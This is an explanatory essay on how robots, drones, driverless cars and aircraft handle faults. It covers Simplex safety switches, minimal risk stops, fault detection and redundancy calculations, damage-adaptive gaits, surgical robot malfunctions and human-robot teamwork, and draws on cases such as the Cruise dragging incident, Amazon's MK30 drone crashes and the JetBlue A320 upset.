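In Simplex, a design that the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, a complex controller normally runs the machine, and a second controller is simple enough for engineers to verify. A switch gives the simple controller control before the machine reaches a state from which that controller could no longer keep it safe. This does not depend on judging whether the complex software can handle the situation. Sha gave the example of the Boeing 777, which had a sophisticated main flight controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. Amazon's MK30 drone follows a similar idea, with a monitoring computer that can hand control to a backup controller.

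If a car is travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) and its backup controller only brakes, at 5 metres per second squared, the car will stop in 10 metres (the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, or 100/10). If the switch to the backup controller checks the situation ten times a second, the car moves one metre between checks. The switch must then act while an obstacle is at least 11 metres away, or slightly more if the complex controller might accelerate in the meantime. The complex controller can be a neural network that nobody fully understands, because the proof of safety covers only the brakes and the switch.

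This works only if the engineers know which states are safe. If oil on the road halves the car's deceleration, the car needs 20 metres to stop instead of 10. A switch still set for 10 metres will act with 11 metres to go, and the car will hit the obstacle at about 24 km/h. Tsai and colleagues raise the same problem for household robots, whose safe states change with what they carry. A robot with a full container has to stop more gently than one with an empty container, so it must begin stopping earlier. Tsai and colleagues add that the complex software must have no way to bypass the switch, and that the robot must still have enough information, time and control to act safely.

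On a street, whether a state is safe also depends on what objects mean. A lane closed off by a row of cones may be empty and leave a car enough room to brake, so a backup controller that considered only distances would have let Waymo's cars enter it. Some recent systems use vision-language models to derive such boundaries from camera images. Tsai and colleagues tested one of them, CORE, in 30 trials with a four-legged robot. In the trials that failed, CORE had misinterpreted the situation or put the boundary in the wrong place, rather than failing to enforce a correct one.

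### Can engineers prepare a robot for events they did not predict?

Marron, Limonad and colleagues (2020) argue in *Expecting the Unexpected* that a robot can recognise a situation it cannot handle. They accept that no designer can foresee everything. People will invent new objects after a robot leaves the factory, owners will use it in places its developers never considered, and several rare events may happen together. But people often handle situations they did not predict well. Courts expect this too, since a judge may ask what a reasonable person would have done.

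Marron and colleagues propose rules that use abstract terms, such as "when you cannot understand what is happening, slow down". Separate definitions specify which sensor readings count as not understanding and what slowing down means for a given machine. It might mean reducing speed on a motorway or stopping at once on a factory floor. Engineers can then write the rule without listing the events that might trigger it.

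Marron and colleagues also want robots to investigate things they don't recognise. If an unknown object blocks a factory vehicle's path, the vehicle could look at it from another angle, search for similar images or push it gently to see whether it is an empty box. A robot should also keep track of its recent actions so that it does not repeat one that failed. They suggest that such a check might have helped a Massachusetts Institute of Technology robot that fell in a 2015 competition while trying to get out of a vehicle that was apparently still moving.

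Copying others can also help. In a video of the 2011 tsunami in Japan, drivers turn round and flee, some probably only because they saw others do so. Similarly, if a car's lane is empty while other cars queue in the next one, the empty lane is probably blocked. A rule like this might have kept some of Waymo's cars out of closed lanes, whatever signs or cones marked them. It could also lead a car to follow other drivers into floodwater, so the car should weigh what other drivers do against other evidence rather than always copy them.

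Marron and colleagues report no trials of these proposals. Their strongest point is that a robot can react sensibly to an event without fully understanding it. For example, a car can slow down for a mattress without identifying it. The difficulty is in defining the abstract terms. If a car drives past a school bus because its software has calculated that it is in the way, that won't trigger a rule about not understanding, since nothing is unclear by the software's own measures. Slowing down may also not be enough, since in April 2026 a Waymo car slowed for a flooded road and then drove on.

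### When is it safe to stop?

Nearly all of these methods end with the robot stopping, at least while it waits for an answer. For cars, SAE International, whose terms the industry uses, defines the minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a vehicle should not continue its journey. "Minimal" is relative to the alternatives. A car parked at the kerb is usually safer than one stopped in a traffic lane, which is usually safer than one driving on with a blocked sensor.

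On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, but it ran over her before it stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman still beneath it and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres), at up to about 7 mph. She survived with serious injuries. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, and in November Cruise recalled 950 cars. According to its recall report, the software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, so it moved the car out of traffic instead of keeping it where it was.

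The fallback caused part of the harm. Pulling over makes sense after a minor collision, because another vehicle may hit a car that stays in its lane. But if a person is under the car, any movement can be disastrous. To distinguish these cases, the software had to classify the crash correctly, right after an event it had already misjudged. Cruise changed the software so that its cars would stay put after certain crashes. A stricter rule would forbid a car from moving after any possible contact with a person until somebody had looked underneath. This would sometimes block a road unnecessarily, but that is a much smaller harm than the one it prevents.

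Staying put can also cause trouble. On 4 July 2026, about a dozen Waymo cars got stuck near the Golden Gate Bridge after San Francisco's fireworks, according to SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars*. Traffic, crowds and unexpected road closures blocked them in, and some stood still so long that their batteries ran out. Waymo's roadside crew cleared some of the cars and tow trucks removed others. Nobody was injured, though one car caught fire after driving over fireworks.

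While its battery lasted, each car was in what Zilberstein calls a live state, meaning that it could still have continued once the road was clear. Once the battery was flat, the car was an obstacle that somebody had to tow. A stop that is safe for one car for five minutes may therefore not be safe for a dozen cars for several hours, particularly if an ambulance needs to get through. Waymo could have planned for the fireworks, because their date was known in advance, but it could hardly have mapped unexpected road closures.

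In *Expect the Unexpected*, Honig and Oron-Gilad (2021) argue that designers should plan for the people around a robot that has stopped. They imagine an 85-year-old woman whose robot assistant develops a sensor fault in a shopping mall while carrying her belongings. The robot's diagnostic program finds nothing wrong, and she can't carry the robot home or leave it there. A security guard could put it in storage only if one person can move it, and her daughter could collect it only if it is light enough to lift into a car. In an emergency, a robot that leads people towards a fire exit at its usual slow walking speed may block those behind it.

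A drone has to land before its battery runs out, so its minimal risk condition is on the ground, and it can reach fewer landing places as the charge falls. A slow descent that endangers few people in a field could injure a child in a playground. If the altitude reading is wrong, as in the MK30 crashes of December 2024, the drone has to land because of a faulty measurement that it also needs for landing.

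Stopping is hardest for a walking robot. The international standard for the electrical equipment of machines allows two kinds of emergency stop. One cuts the power immediately, and the other brings the machine to a controlled halt first. A robot arm with brakes on its joints can hold its position after either. A two-legged robot balances by constantly adjusting its motors, so if someone presses the stop button mid-step, it falls and may land on that person. A four-legged robot also collapses without power, but from a lower height and usually onto its belly.

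In 2025 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) was drafting a safety standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that have to balance actively. ISO typically takes about three years to develop a standard, so this one is unlikely to appear before 2028. Until then, manufacturers have to adapt rules written for machines that stay upright when switched off. To avoid falling, a balancing robot can crouch or sit down before its power goes off. This takes time and clear floor space, and the robot's motors, balance sensors and power supply must still work after whatever fault made it stop.

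## How do robots cope with failing hardware?

A robot's fallback, such as braking, landing or sitting down, can use only the hardware that still works. Engineers therefore try to detect faults early, while the robot has enough working hardware to finish the movement.

### What breaks, and how

The simplest fault is a dead component, such as a camera that sends no image or a motor that stops turning. Software can detect this almost at once. A stuck component is harder to notice. An altimeter that always reports 40 metres appears to work while a drone hovers at that height, and is wrong only when the drone climbs or descends. A drifting sensor's error grows so slowly that no single reading looks odd. Technicians probably dread intermittent faults most, such as a loose connector that cuts out on a bumpy road but works in the workshop.

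Actuators are the motors, joints and brakes that move a robot. When they fail, a knee may seize and stay bent, or a chipped propeller may give less thrust than the software predicts. A worn battery's voltage may be normal at rest but drop when the motors draw a heavy current, which can restart the computers mid-manoeuvre. A computer can freeze, or keep running with one wrong number in its memory. A radio link can fail, or deliver a command too late to suit the situation.

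Sometimes a robot has problems without a broken part. In Arizona, dust disturbed the altitude readings of Amazon's MK30 drone, even though Amazon had expected more dust there than elsewhere and had designed the drone for it.

### Comparing a measurement with a prediction

Most fault detection compares a sensor's reading with the reading that a model of the robot predicts. The difference is called the residual. Suppose a drone is 66 metres up and descending at 2 metres per second, and its software checks the altimeter ten times a second. The model predicts 65.8 metres for the next check. If the altimeter reads 65.5 metres, the residual is 0.3 metres, which may be ordinary noise. If it reads zero, the residual is 65.8 metres and the altimeter must be wrong, because even in free fall the drone would take more than three seconds to reach the ground.

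Small residuals are harder to judge, and the engineers have to choose a threshold. Suppose the altimeter's noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. With a threshold of 1.5 metres, or three standard deviations, a healthy altimeter exceeds it in 0.27% of checks, which at ten checks a second means a false alarm about every 37 seconds. Raising the threshold to 2.5 metres reduces this to one false alarm in about two days of flying. But if the altimeter develops a constant error of 1 metre, detecting it takes 0.6 seconds on average with the lower threshold and more than a minute with the higher one, which is too long for a drone that is about to land.

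A common compromise is to keep the low threshold but raise an alarm only after three violations in a row. False alarms then occur about once in two months of flying, and a large error still triggers the alarm in 0.3 seconds, but the 1-metre error takes about half a minute to catch. The calculation assumes that the noise in each reading is independent of the noise in the one before. A cloud of dust may disturb dozens of readings in a row, and three violations would then be hardly stronger evidence of a broken sensor than one.

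The method can miss drift entirely if the model starts from readings of the sensor it is supposed to check. If the altimeter's error grows by a centimetre at each check, every residual is tiny, but after a minute the height is wrong by 6 metres. The remedy is to predict the height from another source, such as air pressure or satellite positioning.

Robots also need to check their actuators by comparing the movement the software commanded with the movement that followed. If a drone tilts left without a command, either a propeller is weak or the wind is pushing it. Measuring each motor's speed and current helps distinguish the two, since a gust affects the whole drone and a chipped propeller changes the load on one motor. If the software misidentifies the cause, it may switch off a healthy motor.

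### Two out of three

When two altimeters disagree, one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. With three altimeters, the software can accept any value that at least two agree on. Engineers call this two-out-of-three voting, and they call each sensor or computer in the set a channel.

If each channel fails with probability p on a mission, the probability that exactly two fail is 3p²(1 − p), because there are three possible pairs. The probability that all three fail is p³. For small p, the total is very close to 3p². If p is 1 in 10,000, the set fails about 3 times in 100 million missions, so voting makes failure more than 3,000 times less likely than with a single channel.

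This result depends on the channels failing independently. Suppose 2% of each channel's failures come from a cause that disables all three at once, such as a power surge or a bug in their shared software. The probability of such a common-cause failure is 0.02 × 1/10,000, or 2 in a million, almost 70 times the figure for independent failures.

| Arrangement | Failures per million missions, all independent | Failures per million missions, 2% with a shared cause |
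|---|---|---|
| One channel | 100 | 100 |
| Two out of three | 0.03 | 2.03 |
| Three out of five | 0.00001 | 2.00 |

Adding two more channels achieves almost nothing, because the shared cause disables them too. With a shared fraction of 2%, redundancy can improve reliability at most 50-fold, however many channels there are. For the set of three to fail no more often from shared causes than from independent ones, only about 0.03% of channel failures could have a shared cause. This figure is hard to check for a particular robot, because events that disable several channels at once are too rare to count.

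Engineers can reduce the shared fraction by giving the channels separate wiring and power, or by using sensors that work on different physical principles. Running different software on each channel helps less than one might hope. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, ran 27 programs that programmers had written independently from the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, apparently because programmers tend to find the same parts of a problem hard.

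A single faulty sensor unit can also get past a well-designed check. On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 pitched down violently over the Indian Ocean, injuring more than 100 people. One of the aircraft's three air data units was sending false spikes in the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The flight computers normally ignored a spike by holding the last good value for 1.2 seconds. According to *Single Event Upset*, an article from SIDC, a Belgian centre that monitors the Sun, a second spike came about 1.2 seconds after the first, just as the hold ended, and the computers treated the aircraft as stalling and pushed the nose down. Airbus then redesigned how the computers processed the angle of attack.

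### Two drones that switched off in the air

Two crashes of Amazon's MK30 drones show how one wrong reading can bring down a drone. Shortly before ten in the morning on 16 December 2024, the first drone dropped a package at a mock house on the company's test range in Pendleton, Oregon, and flew back to its landing pad. At 217 feet (66 metres), its software cut the power to all six propellers, and the fall destroyed it. Four minutes later, a second drone cut its power at 183 feet and fell, according to Bloomberg's investigation, which Claims Journal reprinted.

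According to the NTSB, as reported in DroneDJ's *Amazon delivery drones crashed after mistaking rain for ground* (2025), newly installed software produced an incorrect altitude reading, which led the drones to conclude that they had landed. No motor had failed. The software stopped the propellers, which protects people nearby when a drone is on the ground but makes it fall when it is still in the air.

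Amazon's earlier drone, the MK27, had two metal prongs on its underside that pushed in when it touched the ground. Engineers call them squat switches and often use them in landing gear. An anonymous source told Bloomberg that the MK27 used a two-out-of-three check, with the two prongs and a lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, as the three sensors. If that description is right, a false lidar reading alone would not have stopped the motors, since both prongs would still have been extended. Mud or ice might jam both prongs at once, but this would be unlikely to happen just as the lidar gave a false reading. The MK30 has no prongs, and three people familiar with its crashes told Bloomberg that prongs might have prevented them.

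Amazon called Bloomberg's reporting misleading. Amazon spokesperson Kate Kudrna said it was irresponsible to assume that replacing one system with another would have prevented a past accident. She also said Amazon had found ways to replicate the removed sensors, and that the drone now used several sensor inputs so that an incorrect lidar reading could not cause an accident. The FAA approved the changes to altitude sensing on 12 March 2025.

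Amazon's point about hindsight is reasonable. A prong can also stick, and if it fails to register a landing, the propellers could keep turning next to someone. The MK27 also needed the prongs more, because it was designed to land in customers' gardens, whereas the MK30 drops its packages from about 13 feet and lands only at its base. But with its remedy, Amazon accepts the main criticism, that a single altitude reading should not be able to stop the motors. It is still unclear whether metal prongs would have been the best second source.

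A robot can often get a second source of evidence from parts it already has. The open-source autopilot ArduPilot, for example, registers a landing only when several signs persist together for about a second, including motors at their lower limit and almost no vertical speed or acceleration. Under such a test, a drone hovering at 66 metres with its motors working hard would not count as landed, whatever its lidar reported.

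Reports conflict on whether it was raining. Bloomberg, citing NTSB documents, reported that the drones were flying in light rain and that the software update had made their lidar more susceptible to it. But the NTSB's final report found no rain in the area that day, according to FLYING. In RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, a copy of the record for one of the drones, the probable cause is an "improper altitude indication from a recent software update" and doesn't mention rain. The record also lists visual flying conditions, but those depend on visibility and cloud, so light rain is still possible.

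A final report normally deserves more weight than earlier documents, and both accounts give the software update as the cause. Whether it was raining still matters for preventing a repeat. If rain triggered the false readings, testers can reproduce them with a hose, but if the air was dry, the trigger was something else and a drone that passed a rain test could still switch itself off. Either way, a second lidar running the same software might well have given the same false readings, since the update produced the same error in two aircraft within four minutes.

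### Stopping safely or carrying on

A fail-safe system stops in a harmless state after a fault. Many industrial robot arms have brakes that springs hold closed and electricity holds open, so a power cut locks the joints without any computer or diagnosis. A fail-operational system keeps working long enough after a fault to reach a harmless state. This is usually much more expensive because another part has to do the failed part's job.

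Some machines must keep working longer than others after a hardware failure. An airliner over an ocean may need to keep flying for hours. A car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) and braking gently at 3 metres per second squared needs 10 seconds and 150 metres to stop, and has to steer throughout. If its steering failed for one second at full speed, it would cover 30 metres, which could easily take it out of its lane on a bend. A driverless car therefore can't make itself safe by switching everything off, as a robot arm can.

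Waymo's safety report, first published in 2017, describes how its cars use backup systems to cope with hardware failure. A second computer runs in the background and can bring the car to a safe stop if the main one fails. A second braking system takes over if the first stops working. The steering has two motors with independent controllers and separate power supplies, and each critical driving system has an independent source of backup power. The car has backup systems for measuring its own movement and for detecting an imminent collision. If the main computer fails on a fast road, the second one only has to steer and brake the car to a minimal risk condition, which is a much smaller task than finishing the journey.

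Two channels can be enough, without a third to break a tie, if each can detect its own failure. In one common design, each channel has two processors that do the same calculation, and it shuts itself off if their results differ. The other channel then takes over.

A backup is much less useful if nobody has checked that it still works. Suppose a car's main and backup steering motors each fail once in 10,000 hours on average, independently, and the car needs the backup for one minute. If both work when a trip begins, the chance of losing the main motor in a given hour and then the backup in the following minute is about 1.7 in 10 billion. If the backup goes untested for 1,000 hours, the chance that it has already failed averages about 5% over that period, and the hourly risk of having no steering rises to about 5 in a million, some 30,000 times as high. Testing the backup before every trip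 therefore reduces the risk more than installing a better motor would.

Duplicating parts does not remove every cause of failure. A collision can damage both steering motors, mud can cover every sensor on one side, and both computers may contain the same programming error. A car also has no duplicate tyres that can take over while it is moving.

Drones need to keep operating after a failure, at least until they land. After multiple system failures, Amazon's MK30 drone switches from forward to vertical flight and uses its onboard perception system to look for a clear landing spot. Amazon rehearses this by simulating failures and adding problems such as fog or an obstructed landing zone, FLYING reports. The rehearsals carry risks too. In September 2024, two MK30s collided at Pendleton during tests of flight with a failed engine.

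### The upset on JetBlue Flight 1230

Aircraft makers have used such designs for much longer than robot makers have. In an Airbus A320, computers move the control surfaces in response to the pilots or the autopilot. Two elevator aileron computers, or ELACs, control the elevators, the tail surfaces that pitch the nose up or down. *AIRBUS A320/A330/A340 Electrical Flight Controls* (Brière and Traverse, 1993) explains that each computer has one channel that issues commands and another that monitors it. Computers of a second type, with different hardware and software, can move the elevators if both ELACs fail.

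On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 was cruising at 35,000 feet from Cancún to Newark, in smooth air and clear weather, when its nose suddenly dropped. The plane lost only about 100 feet (30 metres), but 18 passengers and four flight attendants, out of 124 people on board, suffered minor injuries. The crew diverted to Tampa without further trouble (NTSB Reports, *October 30, 2025 · Airbus A320-232 · N605JB*, 2025).

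AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset* reports that JetBlue identified ELAC 2 as the cause and replaced it. The autopilot stayed engaged. The French investigators' notice, BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, gives the preliminary finding that the nose-down movement lasted four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, and probably occurred during a switch from one ELAC to the other. This finding doesn't establish whether the switch disturbed the elevators or followed the fault that did.

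The redundancy worked by the usual standard. One computer failed, the aircraft recovered within five seconds, and everyone survived. The injuries occurred because a spare computer can take over only after the fault is detected, and people who are standing or not wearing seat belts can be hurt in the meantime.

Airbus warned airlines on 28 November that one model of ELAC, a flight-control computer, was vulnerable to solar flares when running software version L104. In the worst case, an elevator could move without a command and overstress the aircraft's structure. The same day, the European regulator ordered airlines to replace or modify the affected computers before each aircraft's next flight, allowing at most three flights without passengers to reach a workshop. The fix was another software version, L103+. About 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected, and fewer than 100 still needed the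 work on the following Monday, according to FLYING's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue*.

The warning came 29 days after the upset, and the fix took a weekend. During those 29 days, thousands of aircraft with the vulnerable software carried passengers. A spare computer protects an aircraft against a random fault in the other computer, but it does much less against a weakness that both share with the rest of the fleet.

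### Was it the Sun?

Airbus said "intense solar radiation" might have corrupted data in the flight controls. A fast particle passing through a memory chip can change a stored 0 to a 1 or the reverse, which engineers call a single event upset. This does no lasting damage to the chip, so a later test may find nothing wrong.

SIDC disputes the solar explanation. Solar particles cause such upsets mainly during proton events, bursts that sometimes accompany large flares, and no proton event was in progress on 30 October. SIDC reports that most specialists in radiation and space weather think the cause was more likely a cosmic ray, a particle from outside the solar system.

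Neither side has direct evidence of a particle. Airbus tested possible causes on a simulator connected to real aircraft computers and hydraulic parts, and ruled out every one except a radiation upset. That conclusion depends on the list of possible causes being complete. The NTSB's investigation was still open in August 2026, and it had not named a cause. On that question, it had reported only that Airbus, in a preliminary assessment, identified the ELAC's software design as a possible contributing factor.

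The source of the particle doesn't change the immediate remedy, but it does affect the risk. Cosmic rays arrive constantly and at random, so each one usually disturbs only one computer. A solar storm raises the rate of upsets in every computer on every aircraft in the region at once. If it makes a failure ten times as likely in each channel, the chance that two of three channels fail together rises a hundredfold, because it depends on the square of each channel's failure probability.

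A storm of about this size struck on 11 and 12 November 2025, before Airbus issued its warning. At cruising altitude, the radiation dose rate rose to nearly ten times normal, the highest in almost 20 years. Researchers estimated about 60 memory errors per hour per gigabyte at the peak. SIDC does not connect the storm with any upset like JetBlue's. Most flipped bits do no harm, because the computer corrects them or never uses the affected number.

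The JetBlue and Qantas upsets were more alike than SIDC suggests when it attributes the Qantas one to internal software and hardware instead of radiation. If Airbus is right, software let a wrong number move the elevators in both cases, although the number came from a particle strike in 2025 and a faulty air-data unit in 2008. Otherwise, changing the software would not have been a remedy. Engineers had worked on redundant flight controls for decades, under regulators' scrutiny, and still discovered this weakness only through an accident. Robot makers with younger designs and less demanding regulators should expect to discover more weaknesses this way.

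### Learning to move with a broken body

It is easier to give a robot a backup computer than a backup leg, so a walking robot that damages a leg in a collapsed building has to find another way to walk. Traditionally, the robot diagnoses the damage and then applies a plan that engineers prepared for it. This requires sensors that can identify the damage and a plan for each kind of damage.

In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2015), a damaged six-legged robot looked for a gait that worked without first diagnosing what had broken. Before any damage, a computer spent about two weeks simulating the intact robot. It described each gait by six numbers, the proportion of time that each leg touched the ground, and rounded each number to one of five levels, which gave 5⁶, or 15,625, combinations. For each combination, the program searched for the fastest gait it could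 find. The resulting map held about 13,000 different ways to walk.

After the damage, the robot tried the gait predicted to be fastest and measured its actual speed. If the map predicted 0.30 metres per second for a gait and the robot managed only 0.05, the program lowered its predictions for similar gaits by nearly 0.25 metres per second and left those for very different gaits almost unchanged. If a front leg was broken, a few failures lowered the predictions for most gaits that relied on it. The robot stopped searching when it found a gait at least 90% as fast as the highest speed predicted for any other gait.

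The researchers tested the robot in five conditions: with one leg shortened, one leg unpowered, one leg missing, two legs missing, and a makeshift repair on a damaged leg. A standard gait moved the intact robot at 0.24 metres per second, but only at about 0.03 to 0.05 in the first four conditions. The robot typically found a replacement gait within two minutes. Its median speed then ranged from 0.17 metres per second with two legs missing to 0.24 with one leg shortened. The method also worked on a robot arm whose joints the researchers had disabled in 14 different ways.

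Learning to walk with two legs missing in a couple of minutes is impressive, but the test conditions were easy. The physical robot walked on a level laboratory floor with nobody in its way. The damage stayed the same while it experimented, unlike an intermittent fault, and the camera it used to measure its speed was intact. The researchers also put the robot back at its starting point between trials. Chatzilygeroudis, Vassiliades and Mouret (2018) eliminated these resets in *Reset-free Trial-and-Error Learning for Robot Damage Recovery*. Their damaged six-legged robot learned while it walked to a series of targets among obstacles.

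In *Teaching robots to build simulations of themselves* (2025), Hu, Lin and Lipson had a robot learn a model of its own body from brief video of its movements. If its body later changes, the video no longer matches the model's predictions. This mismatch is again a residual, calculated for the whole body instead of one sensor. The robot can then update the model from new video and use it to plan its movements. This avoids some of the trial and error, but it requires a clear view of the robot, which smoke or rubble might block.

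All of these robots could tolerate some failed attempts. A six-legged robot that tries a bad gait sinks onto its belly, but a two-legged one falls over, and a drone at 66 metres has less than four seconds before it hits the ground. For machines like the last two, engineers have to prepare the response in advance. *Stability and control of a quadrocopter despite the complete loss of one, two, or three propellers* (Mueller and D'Andrea, 2014) does this for a drone with four propellers. After losing one, the drone gives up control of its heading and spins continuously, but it can still control its height and position well enough to land. The calculation covers only lost propellers, so it would not help with a broken altimeter.

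Another option is to train a neural network on thousands of simulated robots with randomly weakened or locked joints. The network learns to adjust the robot's movements using its sensor readings, so the real robot can respond to damage without a separate search. But the developers have to choose which kinds of damage to simulate, and they may leave one out.

None of these methods has the evidence that a safety-critical robot would need. A laboratory can show that a robot walks again after losing a leg. But by the zero-failure bound, showing that the robot falls on a person in fewer than one in 10,000 recoveries would take about 30,000 recoveries without such a fall, and developers would need that many for each kind of damage they wanted to treat separately.

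### When a surgical robot malfunctions

Surgical robots have a long public record of hardware problems. In the most common type, the surgeon sits at a console and uses robot arms to move small instruments inside the patient, so the robot has little autonomy. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, 2016) analyzed 10,624 reports that the US Food and Drug Administration received from 2000 to 2013. The reports included 8,061 device malfunctions, 1,391 injuries and 144 deaths.

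In 14.7% of the reports, burnt or broken pieces of instruments fell into the patient. Electrical arcing accounted for 10.5%, unintended instrument movements for 8.6%, system errors for 5% and problems with the video image for 2.6%. Redundant computers would have prevented few of the broken instruments. But when the image is lost, the surgeon can't see the instruments to move them safely.

In 1,104 cases, or about one in ten, the team interrupted the operation. They restarted the robot in 3.1% of all reported events, switched to surgery without the robot in 7.3% and rescheduled the operation in 2.5%. The percentages add up to more than one in ten because some teams did more than one of these things, for instance restarting the robot and then deciding not to use it.

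The reports do not give a reliable failure rate, because hospitals and manufacturers miss some events and a death during robotic surgery may have nothing to do with the robot. Alemzadeh and colleagues calculated about 83 reported injuries and deaths per 100,000 operations, a rate that stayed roughly constant over the years. Without a comparable count for conventional surgery, this rate does not show whether the robots made operations more or less dangerous.

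*Robotic Equipment Malfunction During Robotic Prostatectomy* (Lavery, Thaly and colleagues, 2008) covered 8,240 operations at several hospitals. The robot failed beyond recovery in 34 of them, or 0.4%. In 24 of these cases, the team found the fault before starting and cancelled the operation. In the other ten, the surgeons finished without the robot, eight through open surgery and two with hand-held keyhole instruments.

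A surgical robot can therefore be fail-safe, freezing its arms after a serious fault, only because the operating theatre as a whole is fail-operational. A frozen robot cannot help a bleeding patient, so the ten patients depended on a crew who could take over. With such a crew, even a failure rate of 0.4% may be tolerable, provided that the surgeons practise enough without the robot and can remove its instruments quickly.

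## Why design robots to work with people?

Some robotics researchers think every robot that works in an open environment should be designed from the start with human help in mind, much as hospitals keep a crew ready to take over from a surgical robot. They argue that people know things the robot doesn't, that people are accountable for what it does, and that robots often need help in practice even when they were designed to work alone. A sceptic can accept one of these reasons and reject the others, and they don't all lead to the same design.

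### What people know and robots don't

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues listed what humans do better than machines and what machines do better than humans. Engineers used such lists to divide work between the two. Bradshaw and colleagues object that these lists cover only what each party does well alone. They include an "un-Fitts list", in which Robert Hoffman summarized findings by the human-factors researcher David Woods about what each party needs from the other. Machines are poor at detecting context and change outside their categories, so they need people to keep their model of the world accurate. People often perceive events only through instruments, so they build machines to keep them informed and help them correct what they perceive.

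The historian and engineer David Mindell describes such a partnership in his histories of the Apollo landings. In 1969 the lunar module's computer was steering Apollo 11 towards a crater surrounded by boulders. Neil Armstrong took over and flew on to smoother ground, while the computer kept the craft steady and regulated its descent. The commanders of all six landings took over in a similar way near the surface and left the computer on.

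In 2021, by contrast, NASA's Perseverance rover steered itself to clear ground on Mars by matching camera images to a map. A radio signal from the rover took 11 minutes to reach Earth. People had marked the hazards on the map beforehand, so the landing used their knowledge without needing their help at the time. The case for having a person on hand is stronger when nobody could have supplied the knowledge earlier, as in a building that has just collapsed.

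### A robot that asks questions

A robot also needs a way to use what people know. *Collaborative Control* (Fong, Thorpe and Baur, 1999) proposed that a robot should treat a person as another imprecise, limited source of information, much like a sensor. The robot works as a peer and asks the person questions, such as whether it can drive through what lies ahead. If no answer comes in time, it decides for itself.

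Ren and colleagues later worked out when a robot should ask questions. Fong, Thorpe and Baur (2003), in *Robot, asker of questions*, studied how people react to a robot's questions. Eight volunteers each used a hand-held computer to drive a wheeled robot around a cluttered laboratory for about an hour. The researchers prompted some of the questions by feeding the robot false readings, such as a rising temperature.

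When the robot stopped and asked for a new temperature limit, one volunteer raised it slightly and expected to be asked again later. Another set it "really high so I won't be bothered again". A third got tired of answering and ignored the robot until it would no longer move. The robot kept asking about its battery because the voltage fluctuated during manoeuvres such as turning on the spot, and one volunteer compared the repeated questions to spam. The same volunteer couldn't tell from the picture sent with "Can I drive through?" what the robot was asking about.

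The volunteer who set the limit very high weakened a safeguard to get rid of an annoyance. A robot that asks too often can therefore end up less safe than one that asks rarely. The study was small and didn't measure performance, so it can't show how common such reactions are. But Fong and colleagues sensibly concluded that human help is limited and designers have to ration it.

### Who answers for the robot?

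In Isaac Asimov's stories, three laws require a robot not to injure people, to obey orders and to protect itself, in that order of priority. Robin Murphy, a roboticist, and David Woods proposed three alternatives in 2009 because Asimov's laws make the robot responsible for safety. Legally, a robot is a product, so after an accident people look for whoever built it, set it up wrongly or failed to stop it.

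Murphy and Woods's first law therefore applies to people. It forbids them to deploy a robot unless the robot and the people working with it together meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. Among other things, Murphy and Woods wanted robots to carry recorders like an aircraft's black box and to respond reliably to a lost radio signal, which many robots did not do at the time.

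The second law in Murphy and Woods's "Beyond Asimov: The Three Laws of Responsible Robotics" requires a robot to respond to people according to their roles. A rescue robot might take orders from its operator, answer a trapped person's questions and ignore a hacker.

Under the third law, a robot needs enough autonomy to protect itself, as long as it can hand over control smoothly. Murphy and Woods compared a robot that depends on its operator for everything to an astronaut who has to ask mission control for permission to duck. They accepted that a pilot might be unable to override some of the computer's commands when a situation demands very fast reactions. They also observed that a robot with more autonomy needs to be better at coordinating with people, because it has more decisions to explain and more control to hand over.

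Some of the 2009 paper's examples are out of date, such as its claim that machines can't hold open-ended conversations. Its argument about responsibility has aged better because it doesn't depend on what machines can't do. However, that argument supports less than a full partnership, because a company can exercise responsibility from an office. It does require that anyone who must answer for a decision has the information, time and authority to change it, so an employee who gets only two seconds to prevent a crash shouldn't be blamed for failing.

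### Help that nobody planned for

Mindell advises anyone who hears of an autonomous machine to ask where the people are and when they do their work. People are nearly always involved somewhere, such as the staff who retrieve Wing's drones from trees. If designers overlook this work, they may build a robot that is poorly equipped to receive the help it needs.

Zilberstein divides semi-autonomous systems by whether their plans allow for human help. A type I system plans as though it were the only one acting. A robot vacuum of this type may be unable to represent that its owner could carry it upstairs. A type II system includes people's actions in its plans, along with their expected delays and mistakes, so a type II vacuum could text its owner and wait. Zilberstein calls a type II system strong if it always stays safe and able to reach its goal while it waits, and weak otherwise.

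Suppose a rescue robot has enough charge for 60 minutes, needs 15 minutes to reach a jammed door in a basement and 15 to get back out, and uses as much power standing as walking. It can wait at the door for up to 30 minutes for advice. If its designers assumed that an operator always answers within ten minutes, the robot is strong under that assumption. But if an aftershock keeps every operator busy for 40 minutes, the robot has to leave without an answer or run out of charge in the basement. A type I robot would have no reason to save charge for waiting. Zilberstein proposes that planning software should first keep the robot in a state from which it can still succeed, and then look for the most efficient way to finish the task.

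More autonomy can also make a robot harder to help. Bradshaw and colleagues describe an experiment in which students played a block-moving game with a computer teammate. Giving the teammate more autonomy did not always improve the team's results. Sometimes the students found the computer's actions harder to follow, and coordination broke down more often.

### Observing, predicting and directing

Designers who accept that people and robots will depend on each other need a way to turn "teamwork" into features they can build. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) offers a method based on three requirements. The person and the robot must each be able to observe the relevant parts of the other's condition and knowledge, predict the other's actions well enough to plan around them, and direct the other through orders, suggestions or warnings. These requirements apply in both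 directions, so a robot should also be able to warn its operator.

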